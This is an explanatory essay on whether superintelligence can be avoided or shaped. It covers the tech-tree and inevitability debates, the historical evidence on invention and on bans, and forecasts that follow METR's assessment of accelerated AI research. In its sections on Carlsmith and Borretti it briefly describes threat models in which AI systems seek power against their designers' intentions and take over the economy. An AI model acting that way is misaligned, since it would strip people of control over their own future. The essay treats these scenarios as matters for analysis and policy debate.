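# Whether superintelligence could be avoided, and how its form might be chosen

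## What would count as avoiding superintelligence, and what as shaping it?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and much of the later debate uses this definition. No such intellect exists yet, though several of the largest AI companies are trying to build one. Some writers hold that somebody will eventually succeed, whatever anyone decides. Bostrom's similar "technological completion conjecture" is that people will obtain every important capability technology could provide unless research effectively ceases. Other writers think humanity can refuse to build a superintelligence. Still others expect some superintelligence to come, but think people can choose its form and influence the order and pace of the steps towards it. These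 writers often talk past one another because "avoiding" and "shaping" superintelligence can each mean several things.

Bostrom's definition doesn't specify what the intellect is made of. AI attracts most of the money and attention, but a human with a greatly enhanced brain could also qualify, as could a brain emulation (a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as the original did) or a well-organised network of many minds. Bostrom distinguishes three ways of surpassing people, which an online reading group summarised in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at work they can divide among themselves. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that no other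 animal can. Bostrom thought that each of these could eventually lead to the others, so a society that permitted only one might not prevent the others for long.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks large companies and states are not already superintelligences, because they outperform individuals at many tasks but not at all of them. He borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If Microsoft or Brazil had played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2000, it would probably have done little better than its own best player. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, set a much higher bar. They require an artificial superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so in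 perhaps a tenth of the time. An AI that outperformed every individual expert at everything, but not such a large group of experts, would meet Carlsmith's definition but not Genewein and colleagues', so a law against superintelligence could forbid or allow it depending on which definition the law used.

### Compute, algorithms and the intelligence explosion

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. Compute grows because chips improve and companies buy more of them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that operations per dollar multiply by about 1.5 each year and hardware spending by about 2.5. Together these account for the roughly fourfold yearly growth of the largest training runs over the past decade. Such runs need enormous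 numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes compute easier for outsiders to observe than ideas or talent.

Algorithmic progress means better methods, which let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A common yardstick is AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to match it has fallen about threefold a year, and a newer estimate for modern models is about sixfold. Multiplying the three rates (1.5 × 2.5 × 3) gives an 11.25-fold yearly growth in "effective compute", which they round down to tenfold. A limit on training compute alone therefore weakens with time. If methods kept improving threefold a year, then after five years a developer under a fixed limit could train a model that would take 243 times as many operations with today's methods. Methods might improve more slowly under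 such a limit, though, because researchers also need compute for their experiments.

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability that occurs when AI systems do the work of improving AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report* (METR is an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI), describes the process as a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which raises the total research effort and so yields still more capable AI. The explosion depends on whether the loop speeds up from one turn to the next even while compute stays fixed. A shortage of compute for experiments could prevent that, as could the growing difficulty of finding new ideas once the easy ones are used up. In the extreme case, growth is hyperbolic. Exponential growth follows dx/dt = kx, with a constant growth rate k, but under an equation such as dx/dt = kx² the growth rate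 itself rises with x, and x reaches infinity at the finite time 1/(kx₀), where x₀ is the starting value. No physical quantity does this, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape well before then, but nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research.

### Four aims

People who want to intervene may want to prevent superintelligence, either by never building it or by banning it until certain conditions hold. Or they may want to shape it, by slowing its arrival or choosing its form.

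*On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) argues for never building superintelligence. Borretti expects that if machines do every job better, humans will become economically useless, then powerless, and finally extinct, and he thinks no law or institution could hold that process back. Better safety engineering would not obviously answer him, because his worry extends to machines that obey their owners perfectly.

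A conditional ban can appeal to people who strongly want superintelligence. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend), has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. The effect of such a ban depends almost entirely on the condition and on who decides that developers have met it. A condition that nobody could ever meet would make the ban permanent.

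Slowing requires no such test. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in 2026 for all the leading laboratories to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. A slowdown is meant to gain time for checking each system before its successor arrives. A moratorium with a fixed end date also counts as slowing, even if its supporters call it a ban.

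Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" policy serves only the aim of choosing superintelligence's form. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, announced it as the company's goal in 2025. According to The News International's *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026), Microsoft has in mind systems that address particular problems, tend towards a single domain and have limited autonomy. The policy doesn't prohibit other developers from building anything, set conditions or require anyone to slow down, so a rival could build an unbounded and highly autonomous system without breaching it. Despite the policy's name, a system confined to one domain does not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so if every developer adopted Microsoft's limits and kept to them strictly, they would prevent superintelligence.

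### Avoiding, handling and solving the alignment problem

Carlsmith offers a second way to sort the possibilities, by what has happened to the alignment problem. He starts from two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety, in his restricted sense, means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and become the dominant actors on the planet. Benefits means having access to the main good things superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases. People who don't achieve Safety have failed on the alignment problem.

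Besides failure, there are three possible outcomes. People avoid the problem if they build no superintelligent AI agents. An agent is a system that plans and acts over many steps with little human direction. People handle the problem if they build such agents and keep control of them, but can't safely use their main abilities. For example, they might trust the agents only with mathematics. They solve the problem if they build the agents, stay safe, and can get the agents to use those main abilities for them.

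Avoiding the problem need not mean giving up the benefits. Carlsmith lists other sources of the same cognitive labour, including AI that is not an agent, agents with narrow abilities, fast AI only somewhat better than humans, and brain emulations. Some of these may be slower or more expensive. He calls an outcome with both Safety and Benefits "victory", however people reach it. He calls Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure", and would accept it if necessary. This is also the present situation, since nobody has built a superintelligence and so nobody has lost control to one.

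The present situation may not last, and Carlsmith asks whether each strategy for avoiding the alignment problem is sustainable. A world that avoids the problem must either prevent superintelligent agents for good or face them later, and then it will handle the problem, solve it or fail. A permanent ban must therefore never lapse, while a conditional ban or a slowdown delays the problem, and its value depends on what people do with the time. Avoidance may also have a less obvious drawback, since it gives up superintelligent help in making later AI safe and in coordinating the people who build it.

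Solving the problem does not settle matters permanently either, since one developer might solve it while a more reckless one is about to lose control. Carlsmith's "victory" also requires only that some humans have access to the benefits, so a totalitarian regime that used an obedient superintelligence for its own ends could satisfy both of his goals. Choosing a good form for superintelligence therefore takes more than "victory", because its form includes whom it serves and who controls it.

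### Where matters stand in late 2026

The leading laboratories are openly pursuing superintelligence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that early versions of "true superintelligence" might be a couple of years away, though he said he could be wrong. OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance the field.

Forecasts shortened sharply in November, after METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal work and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI, as Rodriguez explains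 in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion). Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If the guess is right, the researchers themselves have sped up far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, estimates the speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Growth in training compute did not accelerate, so the doubling must come from methods alone, which must be improving roughly two to three times as fast as before. New methods come from labour and from compute for experiments. If output depends on the square root of each, labour must have grown by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times, and somewhat more because ideas get harder to find. Cotra's final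 estimate is about tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at around twelvefold. This is suggestive, but people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them, and the square root is only a modelling assumption.

Forecasters read this evidence differently. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In January, several of the same forecasters had predicted superintelligence in 2034, according to *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* from Romania's Antena 3. Mowshowitz puts the chance that an AI able to replace the research staff will arrive in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind,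 said superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. Davidson accepts that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but still finds compute bottlenecks very plausible and calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

Experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in 2025 were at the slower end, giving only a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030 in which AI could, among other things, write a prize-winning novel and compress years of research into days, according to the Ukrainian site BIN.ua's *Експерти не вірять у швидке досягнення суперінтелекту, про який говорять техлідери*. That survey came before METR's findings, so it is weak evidence of what the same experts would answer now. Genewein and colleagues allow for anything from explosive change within months to slow shifts over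 decades. The range is wide partly because the milestones differ. An AI that can take over AI research is a narrower achievement than one that outdoes people at everything.

### Inevitable by when?

With forecasts this far apart, calling superintelligence "inevitable" conveys almost nothing unless the speaker adds a date. Borretti points out that without one, the word covers the whole future of humanity, in which nearly anything will happen, including human extinction. Even if machines will dominate in a million years, it doesn't follow that anyone should build them today. He proposes the term "n-inevitable" instead, where n is a number of years. Calling superintelligence 10-inevitable means claiming that it will certainly arrive within ten years, which other people can dispute.

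To be 10-inevitable, superintelligence would have to arrive within ten years under every policy that people could realistically adopt, including those they have so far declined to try. Forecasts that it will arrive soon do not establish this, because they estimate what will happen if people carry on as they are. Lifland and colleagues assume in theirs that nobody deliberately slows development substantially, and Mowshowitz likewise expects a pause or a slower pace to lengthen the timelines.

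Borretti denies that it is, mainly because the industry is so concentrated. He counts two companies at the frontier, both in one city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly and have little political power to resist regulation. The count is too low if one includes Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, and the small number of builders shows that governments could find them, but not that governments would stop them. Still, such an industry is far easier to restrain than a lone programmer with a laptop. It may not stay this concentrated, however. If operations per dollar keep growing 1.5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the cost of training a model to a fixed level falls 4.5-fold each year, and by a factor of more than three million over ten years. These trends may well break before then, but Borretti's argument is much stronger if n is five than if it is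 fifty.

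## What does the tech-tree view claim, and does the evidence support it?

A tech tree represents technology as a network of capabilities, each reachable only after its prerequisites. Nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about how much choice the tree leaves, and in particular whether they could decline a capability within their reach or choose which branch to take to it.

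### Bostrom's conjecture

Under the technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom (2009) stated in *The Future of Humanity*, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease". A technology counts as possible if physical laws and material constraints permit it, even if nobody today knows how to make it. Restatements of the conjecture sometimes drop the word "important". In the EA Forum's short entry, *Technological completion conjecture*, humanity obtains every capability that physics allows, which would include many trivial ones that nobody will ever develop.

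Bostrom thinks something like this is plausible because researchers tend to reach even neglected capabilities eventually. They may get there by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that it takes very little effort. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines where the sand piles up first, but the box fills if they keep pouring. Funding one field over another can therefore bring some capabilities forward without changing which ones people eventually develop.

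Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continued. A permanent ban on superintelligence that left the rest of science alone would be an example of the second. So anyone who thinks that superintelligence is possible and that such a ban could last forever must also think the conjecture false. That position is reasonable, since Bostrom himself says that one might find the underlying idea plausible and still look for exceptions. The box of sand analogy doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves out any attempt to block a particular technology.

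One could also accept the conjecture but expect its condition to fail because research effectively ceases. That would happen if humanity died out. It might also happen in what Bostrom calls a plateau, for example if a very stable political system with greatly increased powers of surveillance deliberately kept things as they were. Few opponents of superintelligence want to avoid it in that way.

The conjecture concerns only which capabilities people will eventually have. Bostrom says the results may depend on the order in which people develop technologies, the laws and cultures into which they introduce them, individual choices and chance. He also allows that if history were re-run, there might be no Industrial Revolution, only a trickle of inventions. A person could therefore accept the conjecture in full and still think people can choose the form of superintelligence, the route to it and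 the century in which it arrives.

Bostrom also points out that having a capability doesn't imply using it. If the relevant capability is the ability to build a superintelligence, people could have it and never use it, so the conjecture could be true in a world without superintelligence. Writers who cite the conjecture as a reason to expect superintelligence need a stronger reading, in which the capability is the ability to do what only a superintelligence could do, because somebody would have to build one to have that ability.

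The conjecture also doesn't help much with dates. In a note, Bostrom collects predictions of the "singularity", an abrupt transformation of the world that many writers expect machine intelligence to bring about. I. J. Good, writing in 1965, expected it before 2000. Vernor Vinge, in 1993, expected it before 2023, and Ray Kurzweil, in 2005, expected it by 2045. The expected date had moved about one year later with each passing year. The missed dates don't refute the conjecture, because it includes no deadline, but for the same reason we can't use it to determine whether superintelligence is 10-inevitable.

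### The argument from Mechanize

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend a much stronger view. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to fully automate the economy and sells AI laboratories simulated tasks for training their models. They believe people will end up with much the same technologies whatever anyone now chooses, and also, unlike Bostrom, that the technologies will arrive in much the same order and by much the same means. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the valley floor.

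Proponents of the tech-tree view start from the premise that each invention depends on earlier ones, in a structure nobody designed. They cite two observations as evidence that this structure governs what people invent: independent inventors often make the same invention at nearly the same time, and societies with no contact develop similar technologies. They then claim that people have never managed to forgo a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" and has no good substitute. They conclude that somebody will build AI that can do whole jobs, because it would be such a technology.

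They also argue that assistants for human workers won't be enough. A vacuum cleaner needs a person in the room to use it, but a manufacturer could send a thousand autonomous robots to clean a thousand rooms with no people in them. Barnett and colleagues think the same holds for virtually every job. They are predicting machines that replace workers, and such machines wouldn't have to greatly exceed human ability at anything. But anyone who accepts their reasoning will probably extend it to superintelligence, which would be even more useful to its owners if they could control it.

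The essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Luke Drago, who co-founded the company Workshop Labs, counts this against them in *Technocalvinism*, the fullest published reply. He remarks that Marx thought the proletarian revolution was a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and that Calvin preached to people whose fate he believed God had already decided. Drago argues that somebody who really thought an outcome inevitable wouldn't need to do anything about it. This doesn't seem to me to follow. Barnett and colleagues say that people can choose whether to hasten automation, and they think it so desirable that every year of delay is a serious loss, so they have a reason to recruit even if they are right that automation is inevitable. Their evidence can be checked, and their commercial interest is a reason to check it.

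A commentator distinguishes two claims in *Human agency at stake*. The first is that people discover the tech tree rather than make it, and the second is that people do not control their technological trajectory. Someone can accept the first and reject the second. For example, no one decided that electric lighting should depend on generating electricity, but that doesn't mean everyone who can generate electricity must install lights.

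### Simultaneous invention

On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of an almost identical design. The patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. Barnett and colleagues also cite the process for smelting aluminium, which Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered independently in 1886, and the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain reportedly first ran in March 1937 and Frank Whittle in April. They quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought that more than one person normally makes a scientific discovery independently, and that discoveries made only once need a special explanation.

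William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled nearly 150 cases of independent discovery as early as 1922. But Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show only that two people can have the same idea. To find out how often this happens, one has to start from all ideas, including those that only one person had.

Clancy reviews several attempts to do this. Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966 and found that 1.2% had already been beaten to their current result. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. Hill and Stein studied structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in one database before publication, and found that more than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of proteins. The figure for patents is far lower. American examiners decided 1,329 disputes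 over who had invented something first between 1998 and 2014. Even if every dispute was a real case of simultaneous invention, these cases make up about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from the relevant years.

These rates can be used to estimate whether someone else would make a discovery if its inventor gave up. Suppose the probability of that happening is p each year. The chance that nobody has made the discovery after n years is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2–3%, Clancy calculates that this chance is still 54–67% after twenty years. On this evidence, most papers and patents would have no replacement within two decades.

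Superintelligence is unlike most papers and patents, however. Clancy finds that many more people pursue an idea when they can see it will be important. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If p for an important idea were 10%, the chance that nobody had found it after twenty years would fall to 12%. Clancy chose the 10% as an illustration, but there is good evidence that p is higher for important ideas. He concludes that the trunk of the tree is robust, while the positions of the branches and twigs are not. Several of the world's richest companies already regard superintelligence as the most important invention there could be, so it surely belongs to the trunk. The evidence therefore favours Barnett and colleagues more than Clancy's low averages suggest.

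But p depends on how many people are trying. Suppose four groups are working on an invention, and each independently has a 2.5% chance of success in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds within twenty years is 1 − 0.975⁸⁰, or about 87%. If one group gives up, the chance falls only to 78%. If a law stops all four and no others take their place, it falls to zero. Simultaneous invention is evidence about the case in which one group drops out. If Bell had died in 1875, the world would almost certainly still have had the telephone, because Gray was working from the same science, in the same country, for the same market. But we can't infer from this what would have happened if the country had banned telephones. So although multiple discovery is good evidence that no particular inventor was needed, it is poor evidence that the invention was inevitable. An AI researcher who resigns in protest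 may therefore change very little, whereas a rule that binds every laboratory is more like the law that stops all four groups.

The lists are also biased, because they include only inventions that at least two people made and so can't include those that many people could have made but nobody did. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, regards multiple invention as common among famous modern inventions, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025), which mentions that Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880. But he also thinks that decades-long delays between a technology becoming possible and somebody making it seem common, or at least might be. His example, which (Roughly) Daily quotes from a history of the laser, is the maser, the laser's microwave predecessor. Its scientific and technical ingredients had existed for decades before Charles Townes combined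 them.

Barnett and colleagues think that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are there, and they give GPT-4 as an example. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like it first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Drago replies that people chose to make AI arrive early. Google published its paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret would have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion-dollar pledge from donors who expected no return. Both may be right, because an organisation that spends heavily to build a model can be expected to train it soon after enough compute becomes available.

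Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described a more careful version of the idea to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and interviews researchers. The main insights behind neural networks came long before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Had they come late, cheap computing would have let any doctoral student stumble on them. A breakthrough therefore can't come before the compute it needs is affordable, and it is unlikely to come long after. This makes it hard to stop superintelligence by keeping ideas secret. But a breakthrough becomes possible only when compute becomes cheap, and chipmakers, investors and governments bring that about.

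### What separate societies had in common

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet Barnett and colleagues point out that both had irrigation, terraced fields, cities on rectangular grids, money, the concept of zero, and a monarch with a hereditary nobility and tax collectors. They infer that the problems societies face often have only one efficient solution. They compare this to the similar camera-like eyes that evolved separately in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives.

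Drago objects that the Aztecs knew of the wheel, which Mesoamerican craftsmen put on children's toys, but never used it for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals, but a wheelbarrow needs no animal, and the Incas had llamas but used them to carry packs. He adds that the Greeks built a mechanical computer to track the heavens in the second century BC, and that nothing comparably complex appeared again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states. Evolution has also produced different results in different animals, such as two eyes in people and eight in spiders.

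This evidence counts against the claim that technologies appear in roughly the same order and in the same way everywhere. It doesn't refute Bostrom, who allows for long delays and for capabilities that people leave unused. Wheeled transport did eventually spread everywhere, but it reached Mexico with the Spanish, so its use there can't show what the Aztecs would have invented on their own. There are also few fully separate comparisons. The peoples of Europe, Asia and North Africa traded with and copied one another for thousands of years, so similar technologies in two of those places may have come from a single invention.

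How alike two societies look also depends on how coarsely one describes them. Mesopotamians wrote on clay, Egyptians on papyrus, the Chinese on bamboo strips and Mesoamericans on bark paper, differences that Barnett and colleagues mention as a detail of local circumstance. The four societies converged on writing, but not on what they wrote on, who could read it or what they used it for. Similarly, the evidence for convergence, taken at face value, supports the prediction that any advanced society will want more intelligence than its members were born with. It gives much less support to a prediction about what that intelligence will be made of or whom it will serve.

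Modern wars offer a better-measured test because they have cut scientists off from one another at known dates. Clancy describes work by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger on the First World War. After the war began, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85% from its pre-war level. Judging by the titles of papers, science on the two sides grew less alike with each year of war. When journals began to cross the lines again, the divergence stopped, though it didn't fully reverse. Isolation during the Cold War lasted much longer. The Soviet mathematicians Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold developed whole fields in which Americans did comparatively little. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had asked everyone he could think of in America about a problem he had failed to solve for twenty years. When the border opened, he found that Soviet researchers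 had done a great deal of work on such problems.

Still, the arrival of Soviet mathematics had no obvious large effect on how much work Americans produced or how often others cited it. Perhaps the most important Soviet results had already crossed the border, or Americans had found them independently. Clancy doesn't know which, and says finding out would require checking whether the hundred most cited Soviet papers that stayed behind the border had American counterparts. Either way, Soviet and American mathematics developed in different directions for decades, even though both governments valued the subject and neither tried to hold it back.

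### Advantages that nobody can refuse

For superintelligence, the premise about bans matters most, because it is the only one about people trying not to build something. Barnett and colleagues accept that societies have restricted nuclear power and human cloning, but argue that coal, oil and gas can replace nuclear power, and that cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They say the real test is a technology with quick, large and irreplaceable benefits. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to prevent it. They also mention Catholic monarchies' attempts to control printing in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth, and the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years.

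These restrictions did fail, but besides covering useful technology, each came from one state or a group of states, and people elsewhere had every reason to ignore it. Encryption was software that anyone could copy at almost no cost, and smugglers could carry the design of a machine abroad. Superintelligence partly resembles these cases, because the finished model is a file that a thief could copy. But the means of producing the model are at present among the most expensive objects in the world, and very few companies have them.

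Drago calls the position unfalsifiable because Barnett and colleagues can say that a technology was decisive if people develop it and that it wasn't if they forgo it. I think this charge is partly right but goes too far. Barnett and colleagues state in advance that a technology is hard to forgo when its advantages come quickly, are very large, and can't be had any other way. Anyone could refute the claim by finding a technology that met these conditions and that people gave up anyway. But nobody has said how quick or how large the advantages must be, so a defender can always set a higher threshold after seeing the case.

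His remark about substitutes matters more. Renewable energy was once too expensive to replace fossil fuels. It became competitive because governments subsidised it and investors supported it while it lost money. So whether a technology has a substitute depends partly on what people have chosen to build. If that is also true of intelligence, someone who wants to make superintelligence easier to refuse could work on the other sources of cognitive labour that Carlsmith lists, such as narrow systems or AI that isn't an agent. Barnett and colleagues would answer that these will always be less competitive, as the vacuum cleaner is less competitive than the robots. But that is an empirical claim about machines that don't exist yet, and the example of the rooms can't establish it.

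The premise also assumes that the advantages go to whoever adopts the technology. Borretti denies this in *On Inevitability*. He argues that humans would not get to keep the wealth superintelligence created, because the machines would take over the economy they had enlarged. He therefore rejects the comparison between refusing superintelligence and leaving a trillion-dollar bill on the pavement. If he is right, superintelligence offers its builders no advantage, and it falls outside the class of technologies that Barnett and colleagues think irresistible. But a false belief in an advantage can motivate people as strongly as a true one, so it matters whether governments come to share Borretti's fear, and evidence and argument can affect whether they do. The premise would be most secure if everyone expected superintelligence to obey its owner.

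Barnett and colleagues admit that delay and regulation may be possible even where refusal is not. Keller, who considers himself a technological determinist, devotes nearly all of his reply, *Water Above the Ocean*, to this point. He points out that not all of Earth's water has reached the bottom of the sea, since some is in lakes high above sea level and some ice has been frozen for over a million years. He also compares how British colonies became independent, to show that an inevitable outcome can come about in better and worse ways. He thinks the empire was bound to end, but Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while in India the end displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Keller's determinism makes him more worried about automation, since he expects governments to treat their citizens worse once they no longer depend on their labour.

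### Competition as the driving force

The academic study of technology has mostly moved away from Mechanize's view. Tudge and Schmitt (2026) write in *Acting Upon Us* that science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies affect each other, has conclusively rejected technological determinism, the idea that technology alone shapes society. Many scholars in the field are social constructivists, who hold that people's ideas, interests and decisions shape technology. When they study the history of the bicycle or the aeroplane, they find rival designs, dead ends, and people who had no idea what the finished machine would look like.

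Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on this subject, told 80,000 Hours that the constructivists had dismissed the large patterns because their methods couldn't detect them. Researchers tend to see technological change as a matter of choice when they study particular decisions, and as necessary when they study centuries. He compares the constructivists to scientists who explain waves by wind and falling rocks. If someone reports that the water is always highest when the Moon is overhead, those scientists should look for a mechanism rather than reject the pattern because they can't see how the Moon would pull on water.

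Dafoe proposes military and economic competition as the mechanism. Replying to a historian who had argued that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody to do anything, he says that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Within a village or a company, people can live and build much as they please. But any way of life needs resources, so it eventually competes for them with others, and for most of history it also had to survive war. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, the others must copy it or risk losing their resources to it. Much of this adaptation happens without fighting because people anticipate the danger, just as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for the aeroplane to crash.

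Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns until, by his account, people forgot how. It helped that Japan was an island few enemies could reach. In 1853 the American Commodore Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more. Within about fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry. The historian Thomas Hughes gives a smaller example. Britain long kept local power stations, which suited its tradition of local government, but moved to a national grid around the time of the Second World War, when the costs became excessive.

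On this account, technology looks autonomous when there are several competitors, at least one adopts it, and the advantage is large enough that the others suffer if they don't. Japan's choice lasted for about two centuries because distance weakened the first condition, and it ended when steam removed that distance. The choice ended badly for those who made it, but how long it lasted counts against the claim that such choices are impossible. Dafoe's mechanism also depends on rivals adopting the technology, so it stops working if every rival is under the same restraint. Whether rivals could ever agree to that is a political question that the structure of the tech tree doesn't settle.

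### A small tree with three routes

Suppose, to keep the tree small, that there are only three routes to superintelligence. People could combine a great deal of compute with good learning algorithms, as AI companies are trying to do. They could combine compute with very detailed brain scanning and run an emulation. Or they could use genetic enhancement to raise people who are far more intelligent than anyone alive today. It is uncertain whether genetics could go that far, but assume that it could. Writing C for compute, L for learning algorithms, B for brain scanning and G for genetic enhancement, superintelligence becomes reachable when the following is true:

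(C and L) or (C and B) or G

A cut is a set of prerequisites whose removal blocks every route. The table shows what happens when people withhold different things.

| Withheld | Learning route | Emulation route | Genetic route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | blocked | open | open |
| Compute | blocked | blocked | open |
| Compute and genetic enhancement | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Learning algorithms, brain scanning and genetic enhancement | blocked | blocked | blocked |

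Only the last two rows are cuts. Compute is a better target than learning algorithms because two routes need it, but limiting compute alone is not enough. Each cut must also hold every year. If each prohibition independently has a 1% chance of failing in any year, the two in the third row have about a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of both lasting twenty years, and the three in the fourth row have about a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of all doing so. The 1% is invented, and in reality the failures might well happen together, since a government that stopped enforcing one prohibition might stop enforcing them all. The limit on compute would also have to tighten over the years as algorithms improved.

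A cut blocks only the routes that somebody has drawn on the tech tree. Bostrom's reason for the conjecture is most troublesome for prevention here, because he expects people to reach neglected capabilities by indirect routes. A well-organised network of many minds might be a fourth route, and it would need none of the four prerequisites in quite the same form.

Some routes to superintelligence are more tempting to pursue than others, however. Children with enhanced genes would take some twenty years to grow up, so the genetic route, like cloning, offers no quick advantage to a country that adopts it. By the standard Barnett and colleagues apply to cloning, people should find this route comparatively easy to forgo. Learning algorithms would be the hardest to forgo, because each step in developing them already earns money. Someone trying to keep every route blocked would need to focus most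 of their effort on learning algorithms.

Shaping requires less than prevention, because the preferred route only has to succeed before the others, which may remain open. How much less depends on when each route would otherwise succeed. Suppose that, without intervention, the learning route would succeed in 10 years, emulation in 30 and genetic enhancement in 40. People content with the learning route need not change the order and can concentrate on what sort of system it produces. People who want emulation to come first must close a gap of 20 years. If extra funding brought emulation forward by 8 years, they would still have to delay the learning route by more than 12. During that time they would face much the same difficulties as people who want prevention, though on one route and for a limited period. They also couldn't withhold compute, the most convenient tool, because that would stop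 emulation as well. They would have to restrict the training of large models while leaving computers available for simulating brains.

Dafoe, speaking to 80,000 Hours, doubted that people can often steer technology this way, because they would have to identify two routes that are both viable with some extra effort and foresee the consequences of each. People can already make a lot of money by knowing which technology will work next, so overlooked opportunities should be rare. He still thinks extra work on AI safety is a good bet, especially on problems that companies have no commercial reason to solve in time.

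The route that comes first may not stay ahead for long either. Each copy of an emulation would immediately have all the original person's skills, and Bostrom expects copying to make the supply of skilled labour grow very rapidly. If some of the copies were computer scientists, they could soon finish the learning algorithms, unless whoever controlled them had decided against it.

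## Have people ever given up a technology they could have built?

Barnett and colleagues propose that people can give up a technology only if it has good substitutes or its benefits come slowly. This is partly a claim about history, and a few researchers have begun to collect cases that could test it.

Katja Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people commonly refrain from building technologies they could build. Grace co-founded AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop and affect society. She was writing for people who feared that AI would kill everyone but dismissed the idea of slowing it down. Some of them seemed to think that holding back a technology would be unheard of. She replied first that the world pursues hardly any of the technologies it could. Most possible machines are useless, so nobody needs to ban them. An AI that would probably destroy the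 world is useless too, because its owners would gain nothing from it. They might build one by mistake, but they would have no underlying economic reason to do so.

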